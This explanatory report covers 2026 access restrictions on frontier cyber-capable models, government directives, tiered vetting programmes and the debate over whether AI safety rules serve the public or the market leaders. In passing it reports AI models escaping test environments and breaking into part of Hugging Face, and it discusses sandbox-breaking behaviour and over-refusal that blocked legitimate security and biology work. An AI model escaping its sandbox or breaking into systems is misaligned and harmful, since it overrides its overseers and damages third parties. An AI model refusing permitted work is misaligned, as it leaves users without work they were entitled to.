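Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had stated in an order that he did not intend to require approval for new models. The two are legally compatible because the June 12 directive relied on export controls, not the order. For a developer, this differs little in practice from required approval, since the government can let a model go on sale without a license and then make the company withdraw it three days later.

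The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). This request was milder than an order and resembled the voluntary process the president had described. If the request came after June 12, though, OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company the government did not want to wait for.

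### Delays and new tiers in August

In early August OpenAI itself announced that it was delaying Astra, its next major release, because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's own safety rules. By November outsiders were testing a later version of Astra, so the delay lasted about three months at most.

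Many defenders were complaining that the models available to them refused too much legitimate work. On August 10, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the external filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

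| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Joining Daybreak Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. OpenAI chose requests that closely resemble real attacks, so Blue's figures would be much better on everyday tasks such as reviewing code. But the results show how much depends on getting into the higher tier. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do, and makes them promise to work only on systems they are authorized to test. From September it also required individuals to log in with a physical security key.

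These checks are meant to keep out malicious people, but they can't stop a model from causing harm by itself. Over the summer, OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a large online repository of AI code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that this risk is also higher for a model with fewer safeguards, and advised customers to run such a model in isolation from the internet and sensitive systems.

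Anthropic also widened access in August. It offered Mythos 5's security abilities through partner companies and its code scanner, Claude Security, and offered open-source developers $35 million in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

### Applying for Mythos

On October 6, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes three tiers. Glasswing members moved into the highest tier.

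| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Finding and checking flaws, analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized practice attacks | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer in practice because of high demand |
| Specialized | Practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

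Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government, so a foreign power company that wants its defenses tested at that level needs the cooperation of American officials. The guide mentions no government role for the lower two tiers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

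An independent researcher can now get access to a Mythos model with a paid account, a government ID and perhaps a selfie, which is a great change from April. The Red Team tier is harder for a newcomer to enter. A security testing company can qualify by showing, for example, that it was recently credited with discovering a flaw. Without such proof, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a client reference or a sample of recent work. A startup founded last spring would not qualify by that route, while its established competitors already have the paperwork. The requirement is therefore a barrier to new companies, although it would also stop a criminal who registers a fake testing company to get access.

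Companies that want to use the program for their customers need separate approval for each product or service. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions directly. An approved company can sell a scanner that delivers only finished results, but it then competes with Claude Security, which already gives large business customers access to Mythos 5.2 outside the program. Anthropic has a safety reason for this rule, because it can't vet its customers' customers, but the rule also lets Anthropic decide which rivals to its own security product can use its best model.

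### The newest models

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, initially for a small number of approved customers because of concern that attackers could misuse it (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws that attackers could use, while staying within the limits that researchers set. In tests before the release, the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

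The restricted models have also become more capable at security tasks than the public ones, so customers outside the program now get a less capable model as well as a less permissive one. In May, GPT-5.5-Cyber was mostly a more permissive GPT-5.5. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the general model at some security tasks and worse at others. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even those that Astra will perform.

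On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved applicants. As before, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos through a separate program (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, so a university laboratory may need approval to use Mythos even if its work is unrelated to computer security.

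In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, the previous version blocked most of those additional requests by mistake.

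Help Net Security also reports a test on 1,829 known flaws, in which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3%. The difference of about 150 flaws could matter a great deal to a bank, since an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. But Opus 5.5 still found more than 1,480, so the cheaper model with relaxed safeguards might be enough for many organizations.

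Some researchers outside the higher tiers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. These attackers don't need anyone's approval, but open models trail the best closed ones by several months on security tasks. Whether a defender in the lower tier is worse off depends on how much of the closed model's ability the safeguards leave available. OpenAI's figures suggest that they leave very little for the most advanced work.

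### Price and time

Over the same months, the price of Anthropic's restricted models fell sharply. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In April, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once the free credits ended, at $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40 in November. At these prices, reading 10 million tokens of code and writing 2 million tokens of analysis costs $500 with Mythos Preview, $200 with Mythos 5 and $160 with Mythos 5.2. Fable costs the same as Mythos, so customers who have only Fable can afford Mythos but don't have permission to use it.

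The restrictions ended, or loosened, after very different periods.

| Restriction | Who decided | Who was shut out | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for partners only, from April 7 | Anthropic | Nearly everyone | 9 weeks until Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards; 6 months until individual security researchers could apply for Mythos |
| Fable 5 turned off, June 12 | US government; Anthropic extended it to Americans | All customers | 19 days |
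| Mythos 5 turned off, June 12 | US government; Anthropic extended it to Americans | The Glasswing partners using it | 2 weeks for about 100 American organizations, longer for foreign ones |
| GPT-5.6 for vetted partners only, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | The public | Apparently over by August 10 |
| Astra delayed, August | OpenAI | All customers | About 3 months at most |

Access can end much faster than it returns. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day the letter arrived, including Americans, although the government wanted to exclude only foreigners. A large American company with staff in Washington needed 19 days of negotiation to get the model back. A small foreign customer could only wait or switch to another model.

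Seven months of restrictions is too little to tell whether anyone will be shut out permanently. Each restriction so far has loosened within half a year, but each newer model has come with new ones, so some customers may always be waiting for the latest model. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By mid-2027 it should be clear whether they do, and whether the people Anthropic turned away in April 2026 can use a model that good without anyone's permission.

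## The dispute over whether AI safety measures protect the public or the leaders

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the restrictions on their models themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants Congress to require every leading developer to adopt some safety measures. Critics such as David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, call this regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated companies instead of the public.

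### Amodei's case for restriction

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that independent testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for disclosure rules, because Amodei thought a law written before the dangers were clear would demand useless work and miss the real problems. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws.

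By September, Amodei also wanted developers to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the online repository of AI code. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

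Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation in November. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, submit to outside tests, and give evaluators the same access as employees. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also stop the training or use of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian governments would take the lead.

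His evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, since models have found real flaws and broken into real systems. The forecast about the internet is an extrapolation from one incident that did little damage. In June he wrote only that biological dangers might soon follow, so a law covering them would come before anyone had shown how large they are.

### Who pays for each measure

Developers would have to spend money and time on mandatory testing. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup that earned $100 million and spent $300 million would be exempt, regardless of how much computation it used to train its models.

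Those thresholds protect small companies but leave some capable models outside the safety rules. A developer with nothing larger than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would be exempt, even though that model slightly outscored Grok 4. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on what a model can do. California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure law, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic acknowledged when endorsing it that it might not cover some powerful models.

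Licensing addresses the same dangers as testing, but it makes the developer wait for permission. Sacks predicts long queues of models awaiting approval. The delay would fall hardest on the first developer to submit a new kind of model, as it did on makers of new medical devices, and on that developer's customers. Anthropic's framework would license the evaluators instead and let a model go on sale unless the government acted against it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says a draft bill the company circulated in Congress would have the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model.

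Protecting a model's weights matters because theft would take every other safeguard out of the developer's control. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident. Much of the cost of protecting weights is fixed, because a thief is just as dangerous to a developer with a hundred customers as to one with a million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small developers from this duty too. But the framework also calls for strong security from anyone who gets a model with reduced safeguards, so a university laboratory might need protection it can't afford before it could study one.

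Customer checks and tiered access are meant to stop misuse and distillation. Most of the burden falls on users, who have to prove who they are and what they do. Thresholds that exempt small developers from testing rules can't relieve users of these checks. A five-person security company might be exempt from every testing rule and still need Anthropic's permission to use Mythos.

Limits on open weights address the danger that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that even a rule worded identically for everyone burdens open developers more. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, the government could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict a model already in use. A company with a closed model can do that in an afternoon, but one that has published its weights has no way to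 restrict the copies other people hold.

### Do rules for the frontier help challengers?

In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei rejected the idea that regulation necessarily concentrates power. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic had objected to the lower limit in an earlier bill, SB 1047. Amodei also favors tougher tests for the best models than for less capable ones, which would give trailing companies time to catch up.

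This is a good answer to the claim that the rules would crush startups, but a weaker one for a company that has just outgrown the exemption. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, so it would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 10%, while one with $490 million would pay nothing and have a strong reason to stop growing. AI Frontiers calls this a regulatory cliff. Lawmakers could reduce this jump in costs by phasing in the duties or by charging large developers a fee to fund everyone's tests.

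The reply also doesn't cover China. Amodei wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China, cut off Chinese access to data centers abroad, and act against distillation. His stated reason is the fear that an authoritarian government with the best AI could gain permanent military superiority. But together his proposals would favor American challengers and hold back Chinese ones, whose open-weight models currently put the most pressure on prices.

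In the same post, Amodei argues that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because the best models need so much compute. He thinks open weights only shift some of that power to whoever owns the chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, organized a July letter against broad limits on open weights. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* lists Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google among the signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Companies on both sides stand to make money if their side wins.

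### The charge of regulatory capture

The best version of the charge that safety measures protect the leaders doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb, while legal liability grows with the harm a product can do. A leader would therefore prefer audits to lawsuits. Its historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

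The charge also covers who would do the checking. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should work inside AI companies. METR says it takes no money from those companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator paid that much has a reason not to upset its client. Anthropic's framework includes sensible remedies, such as paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random, but neither is in place when a developer picks and pays its own evaluator.

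Critics also see a cartel forming. Competitors who agree to slow down together don't lose customers to each other, while the public waits longer for better products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's help because of antitrust law. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes Sacks telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead". He wrote that they are the frontier, so they can slow it down without a law, an antitrust exemption or evaluators for competitors who are further behind.

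AI companies can slow down voluntarily, up to a point. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, and Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary promises could endanger the public. Liability also has limits. If a company worth $1 billion causes $100 billion in damage, its victims can recover at most 1% of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it far less than it should. The September essay did not discuss product liability, an omission Townhall criticized, but in November Amodei proposed keeping existing liability in full alongside the new rules.

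Some of the critics' other claims are weak. Townhall expects the four-month gap between open and closed models to close unless regulators intervene, but Epoch AI's measurements show no sign of that. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) warns that a ten-person startup couldn't cope with complex compliance rules, although Anthropic's thresholds would exempt it. The article's comparison with drug approval is more useful. If makers of brand-name drugs wrote the approval rules for generics, they could make approval so expensive that no generics appeared. An AI agency that revises its thresholds every year, as Anthropic suggests, would give the leading developers a yearly opportunity to lobby for similarly expensive requirements.

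Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that regulated industries can stay competitive. San Francisco has food safety rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small ones do. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars. There are also so few frontier developers that losing even one to compliance costs would matter.

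Other critics worry that the rules would be too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that required tests and risk reports would make a reluctant company change anything. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions, and that embedded evaluators haven't received the full access they were promised. Rules like that could burden newcomers with paperwork without making the public safer.

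### The case for openness

Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make weapons, but he objects to a "permissioned frontier" where a few companies decide who may do research. He describes an Anthropic policy that let the company secretly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski criticizes the company for thinking the decision was its to make. He also argues that openness makes technology safer, citing medicine and aviation, which improved when outsiders could find mistakes.

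The Hugging Face break-in supports him. When the company's staff investigated the attack, they turned to a leading closed model, but its safeguards against hackers blocked their requests. They finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that nobody could switch off.

AI Frontiers takes a more legal approach, arguing that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a danger that less burdensome measures can't address. Otherwise, businesses would have to rent essential tools from a few companies. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, many for uses the original companies would never have pursued.

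The article also stated that the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage, which is no longer true of cyberattacks. But it would accept requiring frontier developers to get independent tests before release and share the findings with the government, which is close to what Amodei wants. They differ on what to do if the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic argued in July that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology, because someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. If that is right, nobody can undo the mistake of publishing a dangerous model, whereas officials can later lift an unnecessary restriction.

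### Chinese models in federal work

US officials and lawmakers have considered going much further than testing. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a White House official accused the company of distilling American models and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. In November, the Republican chairs of the two House committees that had studied Chinese models recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

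Amodei had explained in July why banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse. Criminals and foreign armies would ignore the ban, and it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. The House chairs were more worried about hidden flaws and dependence on China, and a ban limited to federal work and critical systems addresses those risks where they matter most.

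The ban could also affect work it doesn't cover, because a contractor with both government and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two systems. The higher price of American models would probably hurt the smallest contractors most. The chairs also want the country to build up its own open models. If that succeeded, contractors would lose little, but the ban could take effect well before a good substitute exists.

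### When a restriction outlasts its reason

Judging each measure separately can obscure their combined effect. Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects three pressures to keep frontier AI scarce: developers hold back their best models to prevent misuse and distillation, they run short of chips, and a government that reviews models for safety gains a bargaining tool it can use for other purposes.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 200 approved companies while they repair flaws in their software. Six months later the repairs are done, but opening the model to everyone would require chips that the developer doesn't have. The approved companies are paying well and would rather not share their advantage. The government is in trade talks with a country whose companies are still waiting for access. The developer, the approved companies and the government now all have reasons unrelated to software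 flaws to keep the list.

Leicht wrote this soon after OpenAI launched Daybreak in May, and events since then support only part of it. Anthropic opened applications for Mythos in October, and the price of its restricted models fell by about two-thirds between April and November, whereas a worsening shortage would be expected to raise prices. But the June directive did sort customers by nationality, and the US government now helps decide who gets into Anthropic's highest tier. Britain began assessing how losing access to American models would affect its economy. China's Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". A country that believes this has little reason to join a safety agreement, whatever Amodei intended.

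### Judging a rule by its effects

Much of the dispute is about Amodei's motives, which outsiders can't observe and which wouldn't settle the matter anyway. A sincere rule can entrench the leaders, as the 1962 drug rules apparently did. A self-serving one can still reduce harm, because a safety test finds the same flaws whether the company that lobbied for it was frightened or greedy. Four questions about a rule's effects are more useful:

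- Does it target a danger that somebody has demonstrated?
- Do its costs fall with firm size, so that a small company isn't paying a much larger share of its revenue than a large one?
- Does it expire unless someone makes the case for renewing it?
- Can the people it excludes appeal to someone other than the gatekeeper?

The answers differ a great deal among the measures of 2026.

| Measure | Demonstrated danger? | Lower costs for small firms? | Expires? | Independent appeal? |
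|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposed testing law | Yes for cyberattacks, less clearly for the rest | Yes, below the thresholds | No, but yearly review of whom it covers | Yes, in court |
| Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait | Partly | Probably, if limited to frontier developers | Yes, for each model | Not specified |
| June 12 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed | No | Officials lifted it after 18 days | None used; Anthropic negotiated |
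| Anthropic's tiers for Mythos | Yes | No, new security firms need extra proof | No end date announced | No, only a new application to Anthropic |

The proposed wait does best on who bears the burden, because the leader bears it. Customers could use a new model while its developer was still waiting to use it for research. The directive does worst, though officials may have had unpublished information about the danger.

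A rule can fail one of these questions and still be worth having. A ban on helping people make smallpox shouldn't lapse because Congress was too busy to renew it, and a government can't always wait for a danger to be demonstrated if that would take an epidemic. An appeal may also come too late, since an applicant who waits six months for a ruling may win access to a model that is no longer at the frontier. Anthropic's framework offers a partial answer with fast-tracked lawsuits and emergency orders that end after a set period unless a court upholds them.

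### Ways to keep both safety and access

A developer can publish its access criteria in advance, which some call a Responsible Access Policy. Anthropic partly did this with its October guide for Mythos applicants, a clear improvement on the spring's lobbying. To do well on the four questions, a policy would also need a way to appeal decisions to an outside body and a condition for ending each restriction, such as open-weight models becoming able to do the same thing.

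Delayed general release, as with Mythos Preview and then Fable 5, is the most thoroughly tested design. Everyone else has to wait, but they aren't shut out as long as the delay ends. Delaying release works best for software flaws, which people can repair in weeks. A few months' notice would help much less against a biological weapon.

Access for outside researchers serves a different purpose because they check developers' claims. Embedded evaluators began work at Anthropic in the fall, and the European Union's code of practice expects evaluators to get versions of a model with few safeguards. These arrangements help people who test models under an agreement with the developer, but they don't help independent scientists when filters repeatedly block their safety research on frontier models. A program like the ones for security and biomedical researchers could give these scientists access at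 little extra risk.

Developers can also release open weights in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sorts models into three zones. A developer would publish the weights of a green model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. Before deciding, the developer should retrain a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would. Current safeguards often fail this test. One method of making a model forget dangerous knowledge broke down after retraining on only ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, although a user can still supply it later.

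Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights last. Staging gives defenders time, but the released model could still turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, and publishing the weights cannot be undone.

Leicht suggests that countries without frontier developers trade computing capacity for guaranteed access. A country would offer an American company cheap electricity for a data center, and the company would promise never to cut the country off from its best models. If it broke the promise, the country could cut the power. With a $10 billion data center at stake, the company would have a strong reason to resist, or at least lobby against, an order from Washington to end access. But it couldn't lawfully ignore such an order, so the guarantee would be weakest against a cutoff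 ordered by the US government, which is what these countries fear most. Leicht gives no example of a country that has obtained such a contract.

Public computing would give researchers a fallback. Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a shared research center with frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. Britain has announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. Anthropic spends several times as much in a quarter, so public money on this scale can support research but can't keep a country at the frontier. Konwinski concedes that the shared center wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that working with less will lead its researchers to ideas those companies overlook.

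Amodei's June essay proposes sharing AI's benefits within a coalition of democracies. Members would trade chips freely, coordinate their safety rules and approve new medicines together, while denying chips to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer, and many of its members still have no nuclear power plants. A coalition could avoid this by promising members a definite amount of computing power, or access to each new model within a fixed number of days. The essay specifies neither. It is more precise about disputes between citizens and the state, where it says anyone facing legal or regulatory action should be able to use AI at least as capable as the government's.
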